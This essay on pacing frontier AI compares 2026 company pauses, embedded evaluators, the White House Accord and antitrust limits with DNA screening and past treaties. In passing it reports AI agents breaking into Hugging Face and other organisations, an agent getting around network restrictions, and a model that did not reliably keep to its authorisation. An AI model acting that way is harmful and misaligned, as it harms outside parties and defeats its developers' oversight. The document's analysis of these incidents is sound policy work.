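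Some of the burden would fall on honest researchers. A false alarm can delay an experiment, and a scientist at a new company or a little-known university may find it harder to prove a good reason for an order. Esvelt expects the American policy to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers. Gronvall also favors spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones.

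### Where screening works as a first step

Screening does better on the five questions for a first step when it is a rule for a whole market than when one supplier decides to do it alone. A government that requires everyone selling in its territory to screen removes most of the disadvantage a supplier would face at home by going first. Its suppliers may still lose foreign orders, but the police gain records and reports that are useful even if no other country follows.

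Other governments can see whether a country has passed a law requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders, and inspectors can place test orders to check whether suppliers obey it. Publishing detailed results would show malicious buyers which suppliers to use, so inspectors would have to publish only overall failure rates and keep each failing supplier's name confidential until it had fixed the problem.

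The main weakness is that the 80% target requires China and many smaller countries to take part, although the United States could write the first effective rule alone. Those countries could adopt standards and tests that NIST had already tried out. The customer credentials used for DNA orders could later also control access to design tools and to laboratories that run experiments for paying clients.

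Restricting design tools is a harder first step, because one developer acting alone achieves little if a comparable tool is free to download. The best tools to restrict first are new ones well ahead of any open version, because their developers can still decide who uses them.

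## What happened when AI companies moved first in 2026

In 2026 no law slowed all the leading AI companies at once, in the way that a law can make every DNA supplier start screening orders on the same day. Several of the companies still slowed or opened up parts of their work between July and December. Their actions are a rough test of whether rivals follow a company that moves first. The test is fair only when the first company accepts a loss mainly for other people's benefit, because a company that stops to repair its own faulty systems, or gives in to public pressure, has reason to act whatever its rivals do.

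### From the employees' letter to the White House Accord

On 28 July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building AI. They wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

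Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a serious disadvantage. Signing required little sacrifice, so the letter is evidence only that they would accept a rule for everyone, like the hockey player who would have accepted a league rule making helmets compulsory.

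The first pauses came in August. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks, and had delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies were mainly repairing their own failures. A developer whose agents attack strangers can expect lawsuits and can't rely on its own product, so it has reason to stop even if nobody else does.

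Amodei's essay of 12 September differed because it committed Anthropic to something the company did not need for its own repairs. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm this. Anthropic promised to give such evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks, "employee-like access" whether or not its rivals did.

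This was a mild form of restraint for the common good. An evaluator may embarrass a company or leak its secrets, but doesn't stop the company from training its next model. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* observes that AI companies present evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down.

Altman promised the same access on the same day. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Of the three, only Altman is reported to have promised evaluators access.

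Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was less enthusiastic. On 15 September he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported. If those concerns were the real reason, Meta held back on its own while suggesting that nobody needed to organise such restraint. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company delayed a model over such concerns or because it wasn't ready.

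OpenAI stopped again later that month, after an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September. The company said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. People outside OpenAI are safer without such a model, but few customers would want it anyway, so shelving it was mostly another repair.

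The next day the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They signed after months of alarming incidents and growing demands for regulation, and all six could make its promises without slowing down, so the Accord counts as a response to pressure.

That leaves two clear tests of the theory, Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators and the six-week training delay it disclosed on 30 November. The delay is the better test because it uses up part of Anthropic's lead, but it is too soon to judge how rivals will respond.

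### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic took 33 days to keep its promise. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, had begun work. NDTV reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto their findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

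Anthropic had wanted more control than that. Reuters reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a large say in what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Other groups evaluating Anthropic still have less freedom than METR. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs approval to publish its conclusions.

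OpenAI took 65 days, and its evaluators have narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations as evaluators on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
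| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, with limits on publishing what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside the company |
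| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't already approved. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

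Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He has a grievance, but he knows the subject well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

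The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Amodei had called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. An evaluator who sees one training run can't assure Anthropic that OpenAI isn't secretly running another, so these arrangements could not yet support a conditional commitment between the two companies.

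OpenAI therefore followed Anthropic part of the way, though some of its reasons may have had little to do with Anthropic's example. OpenAI linked the assessments to the Accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced it to act. California sued on the day of OpenAI's announcement, but the lawsuit probably did not prompt the move, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* had appeared three days earlier. Anthropic's example probably had the most influence on the form of the promise, since Altman adopted Amodei's demand for employee-like access on the day Amodei published it.

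### A timetable for the Accord

The Accord fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its main promises. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outsider and a board committee will add further checks. None of this is legally binding, and President Trump described it as self-policing.

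Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold their first board reviews. The Accord has mainly produced a timetable so far, but this still helps a company worried about acting first, because all six are supposed to bear the burden of an audit at about the same time.

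A company that hires a lenient auditor can meet the deadline without learning much. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the Accord's independent assessments and asks who checks the assessors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but her concern is reasonable because the companies choose their own assessors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported when the companies signed the framework that the administration was considering whether to give it legal force. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

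### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's August pauses kept it out of the market only briefly. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Four days later, Fable 5.1 and Astra were tied for first place, with 53 points each, in an index of many tests compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

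By 29 September, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. Anthropic had released it on 22 September, before OpenAI announced its second round of pauses, so those pauses did not put Anthropic ahead. But they may have made it harder for OpenAI to catch up. OpenAI lost its planned October release, and Google announced its next leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

Reported revenue shows no sign of damage. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion according to a 13 August report, and nearly $70 billion according to a 29 September Axios report. The later figure comes from unnamed sources and may not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single unnamed source quoted by Reuters. That figure predates both companies' pause announcements, so it can't show how Anthropic's own pause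 affected its revenue.

Even accurate figures for a few weeks would be weak evidence of whether the pauses hurt the companies. If OpenAI's revenue rate really rose by $30 billion in 47 days, a two-week delay in that growth would have left the rate about $9 billion lower at the end of September, but outsiders would still have seen very fast growth. The companies also kept selling their existing models during the pauses, and most of the abilities of a model released in September come from earlier work. Any loss from interrupted training would show up in later models, perhaps in 2027.

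The two companies also paused at about the same time in August, so neither fell far behind the other. Each was responding to its own accident, and they had not coordinated.

The August pauses had a definite end, at least for OpenAI's largest run. For the September pause, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Because OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident enough, its rivals can't plan around that pause or promise to match it.

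### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But if it had agreed with OpenAI to pause in August, the two companies might have broken American competition law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against such a deal.

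The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits and harms to competition. But they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification, because competitors who produce less together can charge more. An agreement not to develop or release AI models looks very much like an agreement to limit output. A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement.

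Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which outsiders test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other companies, which then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small.
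- If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can order pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's product.
- If the companies formally promise each other to pause, the risk is greatest.

The firm terms that would let each company trust the others are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A conditional commitment therefore becomes legally dangerous when a rival accepts it, which is also when it begins to work.

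Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead concedes that judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that protects people who never buy the product. But the companies could face years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

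The fear of such lawsuits already limits much smaller forms of cooperation. American developers want to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation but had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives another example. If several companies wanted to let the government examine a new model for more than 30 days before release, each might fear falling behind competitors by doing so alone, yet they could not agree on a longer period without legal risk.

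On 23 July, senators and representatives from both parties introduced a bill to protect companies that coordinate delays over certain serious risks, including weapons and loss of control over AI. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in advance and prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. A court could still forbid a delay that was likely to make the risks worse. Just Security's contributors helped develop the idea for the bill, so they aren't neutral judges of its safeguards. Like the DNA screening bills, this one will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

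Competition law is a real obstacle to the second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies agree on limits. But the Sherman Act didn't prevent OpenAI from giving its evaluators wider access. It also wouldn't block a law requiring all the companies to slow down, because a company that obeys such a law isn't conspiring with its competitors.

### Rules that suit the companies asking for them

Rivals who agree to do less often do it for profit, so competition law treats such agreements with suspicion, and many critics see Amodei's proposals the same way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposed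 regulation would impose burdens that only large, established companies could bear.

The same article questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article says some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. The article also says Anthropic is paying another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The direct payment is the more serious concern, because a firm that depends on a client has a reason to please it. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no shares in the company they assess. A regulator could largely solve the problem by choosing the evaluators itself.

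Amodei answers the charge of shutting out small firms by saying that Anthropic has supported exemptions for them. According to Lawfare, he cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Start-ups dispute that such exemptions free them from the burden. The exemptions also don't help a company whose revenue has just reached that threshold. Compliance costs of $20 million a year, for example, would be 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million but only 0.05% for one earning $40 billion.

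Amodei may sincerely fear the danger and still benefit from the rules he proposes, so it is more useful to ask whom each rule would hold back than whether he is sincere. Audits and reports burden small companies most, but a limit on the speed of frontier development would restrain the leaders most and give the companies behind them time to catch up. Amodei asked for both kinds of rule in November, but the six companies that signed the Accord have agreed only to audits and other internal checks.

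## Whether small agreements have grown into larger ones

People who welcome modest agreements like the White House Accord usually hope stronger ones will follow. Governments have started small with other dangers too, and the results were very different in four well-known cases.

| Danger | What the first agreement cost its members | What came next | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Vienna Convention, 1985: almost nothing beyond research and sharing data | Binding cuts in 1987, then a full phase-out agreed in 1990 | Substitutes, few producers, trade restrictions and aid |
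| Climate change | Framework convention, 1992: reports and a non-binding aim | Binding cuts for rich countries in 1997, then self-chosen targets for all in 2015 | Expensive cuts, weak penalties and a dispute over who should act |
| Nuclear tests | Partial ban, 1963: tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground | A size limit in 1974 and a complete ban in 1996, which is not in force | Doubts about detection, and armies that still wanted to test |
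| Biological weapons | Convention, 1972: weapons that most governments thought they could do without | Still no inspections after more than 50 years | Secrecy, and laboratories that are hard to inspect |

### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Under the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised little more than to study the problem and share their findings. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, before the first of those cuts was due, they agreed to stop using CFCs altogether by 2000. Two years later they brought the date forward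 to 1996 for rich countries. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and the world now uses about 98% less of these chemicals than in 1990.

The protocol is unusually easy to tighten because a two-thirds majority can lower the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all members without a new round of ratification. Most environmental treaties now have an amendment procedure, but it usually lets each government block a change or opt out of it.

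Substitutes made the cuts affordable. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argues that the United States could lead because its big chemical companies had developed acceptable substitutes and so had a reason to lobby for a treaty. But DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely again. The prospect of regulation therefore helped produce the substitutes that made regulation easy. American producers also preferred an international limit because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them while their European competitors carried on.

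The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to join. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and later could not sell to them. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers as more countries joined. Poor countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *Institutionalization of a cleavage* (Castro and Kammerer, 2021) reports wide agreement among scholars that this special treatment for poor countries explains the protocol's success.

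The ozone hole over Antarctica, which often gets the credit for the ozone agreements, probably did more to speed up the phase-out of CFCs than to produce the first cuts. British scientists reported the hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention. It alarmed the public, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it when governments met in Montreal, and the chief American negotiator later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately left it out of their talks. Scientists established the link over the following months, and DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

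The United States also had good reason to act alone. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits over many decades, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency estimated that Americans would gain more than $1 trillion even if no other country joined. Few actors considering a precaution can expect the benefits to exceed the costs by so much.

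### Climate

Governments modelled their climate treaties on the ozone ones. In the framework convention of 1992, they agreed to report their emissions, and rich countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, but developing countries made no such promise.

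Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The United States never ratified the protocol. Like the ozone treaty, the protocol gave developing countries easier terms, but it set no date for them to start making cuts too. Castro and Kammerer warn that such a rigid division can lead to stalemate.

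The protocol's penalties were also weak. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%, but it could avoid this by refusing to take part in that period. Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. All 36 countries that took part fully in the first period met their obligations, though nine did so by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. Russia and Ukraine had also been far below their limits from the start because their industries had collapsed after 1990.

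Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls Kyoto's limits too generous, but argues that tighter ones would achieve nothing unless a treaty could also make countries join and comply. Trade restrictions might do this, as they did for ozone, but he doubts that governments would find severe ones credible or legitimate. Almost every product takes energy to make, so restrictions would have to cover far more than refrigerators and spray cans. He recommends splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements, for example on individual gases.

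Governments chose a different approach in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Each country sets its own target and must report on its progress, but nobody penalises a country that falls short. Nearly every country joined, though the United States has since left twice. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for part of the improvement, and the agreement may have encouraged governments to support them. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

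The ozone and climate agreements started similarly but led to different results. A handful of companies made most CFCs and could profit from selling the replacements, while fossil fuels powered most of the world economy.

### Nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Inspections mattered because distant instruments could easily detect an explosion in the air but could not always distinguish a small underground one from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August the three countries settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could check from outside the other's territory.

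The partial ban greatly reduced the danger from radioactive fallout. The average person's dose peaked in 1963 and had fallen by more than 90% by 2000. France and China did not sign, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The next steps were slow. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the treaty took effect only in December 1990, when the Cold War was ending. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States carried out its last in 1992. Governments finished negotiating the complete ban in 1996.

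The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still isn't in force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device between 1999 and 2025. Governments that refuse to be bound by a rule may still follow it, but they can abandon it more easily. President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered new tests, though his energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions.

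### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to promise the same. The country lost little by going first, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its research on biological weapons risked showing poorer enemies how to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and possessing these weapons but provides no means of checking whether countries comply.

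The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that looked after the treaty. Around the time it signed, it began to expand its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories that claimed to do civilian work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

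Members began negotiating inspections in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and could expose honest companies' secrets. The objection was serious, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, but it also suited governments that did not want inspectors in their own laboratories. Members still exchange annual reports on their research, but many fail to send them.

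The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had one larger successor. It obliged members to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and in January 1993 they signed one that provided for inspectors and required them to destroy existing stocks. But that took 21 years, and the end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s probably mattered more than the earlier promise to negotiate.

### Why easy treaties succeed

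Two well-known arguments from the 1990s suggest that climate is the more typical case. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) notes that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between countries, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying in than by leaving. He finds that many countries will keep such a treaty only when they gain little more by cooperating than by each acting for itself.

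The earlier example of ten actors and a precaution that costs 20 shows why. When each precaution was worth 10 to every actor, a coalition of three could last but not grow. The table varies how much each precaution is worth.

| Worth of each precaution to every actor | Total gain if all ten take it | Members the coalition can hold | Total gain from that coalition | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
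| 4 | 200 | 6 | 120 | 60% |
| 10 | 800 | 3 | 240 | 30% |
| 18 | 1,600 | 2 | 320 | 20% |

When each precaution is worth only 4, six actors must act together before any of them gains, so each knows that the coalition may collapse if it leaves. Two actors are enough when each precaution is worth 18, and the other eight can benefit without acting. Because fewer actors take part as precautions become more valuable, more of the potential benefit is lost.

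In Barrett's second model, countries meet repeatedly and can punish cheats, but only with threats they would want to carry out. If a hundred countries have agreed to cut pollution and one cheats, the other 99 could threaten to pollute as well. But that would hurt all of them, and they would do better to forgive the cheat and carry on. The cheat knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it. In both models, Barrett finds that treaties can do little when many countries share the problem. This is less discouraging for frontier AI, where two countries matter most, than for climate.

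*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that governments may keep their treaties because they sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper responded to other researchers, who had found that governments usually keep their treaties even without penalties and had concluded that penalties matter little. It compares their reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes because it has chosen easier music. Downs and colleagues call the size of the change a treaty requires its depth.

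In one example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if they cut tariffs together, but each can gain more for a while by cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the cut. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

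Arms control fits this argument fairly well. The second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, signed in 1979, limited missile launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. But Washington and Moscow agreed to deep cuts between 1987 and 1993, with no formal penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues discount these treaties because the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier plans are a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That is reasonable, but a theory becomes hard to refute if its supporters can set aside the clearest exceptions.

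Skeptics also doubt that the Montreal Protocol caused the cuts in CFCs, arguing that most came before governments ratified it and that producers were willing to make them anyway. They rely partly on a study whose figures ended in 1989. Most of the fall in CFC use came later, and countries such as China and India, where use was growing, would hardly have stopped so soon without the protocol's fund for developing countries and its trade restrictions. The objection is stronger for the American cuts of the 1980s than for the protocol in its later form.

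The argument doesn't imply that a shallow treaty must stay shallow. Downs and colleagues predict that as members deepen a treaty, they will also need to strengthen its penalties. World trade is their best example. For decades, a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling against it. When governments created the World Trade Organization in 1995 and greatly lowered trade barriers, they abolished that veto and set time limits on disputes. (The United States later blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so countries can again avoid some rulings.)

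A better choice of rule can also make cheating harder. From 1954, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but crews widely ignored the limits because nobody was watching. In 1978, governments agreed to require tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could see in port. Inspectors could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Nearly all owners complied.

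### Do broad, weak treaties deepen?

Downs and his colleagues scored 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed, rating how much each had changed its members' behaviour and how strong its penalties were. Agreements with stronger penalties tended to have changed behaviour more, with a high correlation of 0.74, but this may be because governments attach penalties to the agreements they already take most seriously.

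He then compared the agreements by how they had started. Fourteen had included nearly everyone from the beginning, made soft promises, required near-unanimity for decisions and had no penalties. Their designers had hoped that governments would learn from each other and gradually agree to do more. Seven others had started with fewer countries and stronger penalties, and admitted more members later. The typical strict agreement was 53% deeper on his scale than the typical soft one, and the difference remained when he allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements had also increased their membership by an average of 308%, which would take one from ten members to about 41.

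Twenty-one agreements are a small sample, and Downs calls the scale crude. The seven may have dealt with easier problems. He also notes that a small group achieves little where the countries outside it are the main danger, as with many weapons. Still, his results suggest that it matters whether an agreement starts with few countries and requires a lot of them, or starts with many and requires little. The European Coal and Steel Community started the first way in 1951, with six countries and without Britain, and grew into the European Union. The Paris Call on AI is closer to the second, since it is open to everybody and sets no shared limits.

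Negotiators often weaken a treaty because they think a strict one would attract too few members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested this belief on more than 200 global environmental treaties made since 1950. Precise obligations seemed to put some countries off, but monitoring and penalties did not. Countries were more likely to join when a treaty offered them assistance or a way to settle disputes. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators need not weaken a treaty to attract members. However, governments may have included penalties only where they already expected countries to accept them.

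Noémie Laurens of the Geneva Graduate Institute lists features that can help treaties change after they take effect, including monitoring, permanent institutions and procedures for adding new rules, and reports that some of these are associated with more frequent changes. Böhmelt (2026) finds that economic interests can hinder such changes. Poorer countries often favour stronger environmental rules, but treaties with many poorer members are less likely to add commitments when those members depend heavily on polluting exports. Both studies count new rules, but a treaty can add many rules without changing what anyone does.

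### Does a small agreement relieve the pressure for a larger one?

The partial nuclear test ban is the usual example of a small agreement that hindered a larger one. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out roughly 550 tests before the ban and about 1,200 after it. Whether the ban increased testing depends on which earlier years one compares with the years after it.

| Years | American and Soviet tests per year, on average |
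|---|---|
| 1951 to 1958 | 34 |
| 1959 to 1960, when both had stopped testing | 0 |
| 1961 to 1962 | 122 |
| 1964 to 1970 | 61 |

Testing after the ban was nearly twice as frequent as in the 1950s, but half as frequent as in the two years before the treaty. These figures can't show what would have happened without the treaty. The ban changed where the superpowers tested, and any agreement that covers only one route to a capability could similarly shift effort to another. If governments limited the size of AI training runs, for example, companies might put more effort into better algorithms.

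There is better evidence that the ban reduced public concern. Fallout had frightened parents, who read about radioactive strontium in their children's milk and teeth, and moving tests underground removed most of that fear. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64% of Americans called nuclear war the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by the middle of the 1960s. By then the Cuban missile crisis had passed and the Vietnam War had begun, so the ban was not the only cause. To win over the Senate, President Kennedy had also promised his generals a vigorous programme of underground tests, which gave the weapons laboratories a stake in continuing to test.

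Experiments with ordinary people have found a similar effect on opinion. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments on support for a carbon tax. People were less likely to favour the tax if they could also choose an easy measure, such as enrolling households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. The researchers think the easy measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the easy measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. In a survey experiment Seth Werfel published in 2017, Japanese people who had just listed the ways they saved energy at home were less willing to support a carbon tax.

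These experiments measured opinions at a single moment, and nobody had to live under the policy. Another laboratory experiment had two stages and gave players incentives like those of countries deciding how much to cut emissions. Some players began with an easier version in which they kept more of the benefit of their own contributions. These players did not come to trust each other more, and they cooperated less when the task became harder. The harm disappeared when players also had to announce their contributions and review each other's. Gradually raising the stakes had helped in the Beijing experiment, but those players wanted to contribute if everyone else did. Starting with an easy task may therefore help in a stag hunt but do harm where people are tempted to free ride.

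Defenders of small agreements reply that a larger one is often unattainable. In 1963 the alternative to a partial nuclear test ban was probably no ban, because Washington and Moscow had failed for five years to agree on inspections. When Britain and the United States wanted to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones in 1970, some governments objected that a biological treaty would reduce the pressure to ban chemical weapons, which was harder. The chemical treaty did take two more decades, but a combined treaty might have delayed both bans.

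A small agreement can also prepare for a larger one while the public loses interest. Starting in 1976, an international group of scientists worked out how to share earthquake data to detect hidden nuclear tests. Their network became the model for today's network of more than 300 stations and laboratories around the world, which monitors the complete ban on nuclear tests. A small agreement's weakness is also easier to fix if the people who wrote it admit it. Hagmann and his colleagues found that people still supported the painless measure after learning how little it would do.

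### Four famous cases

Writers on AI treaties return to these four cases because they are famous, partly for having turned out so well or so badly. Hundreds of dull agreements that neither grew nor collapsed get less attention. Ozone is a clear success, and biological weapons a clear failure to add inspections, but the other two cases are harder to classify. The test ban led to a broader treaty that has not entered into force, and the climate treaties gained members but lost binding targets.

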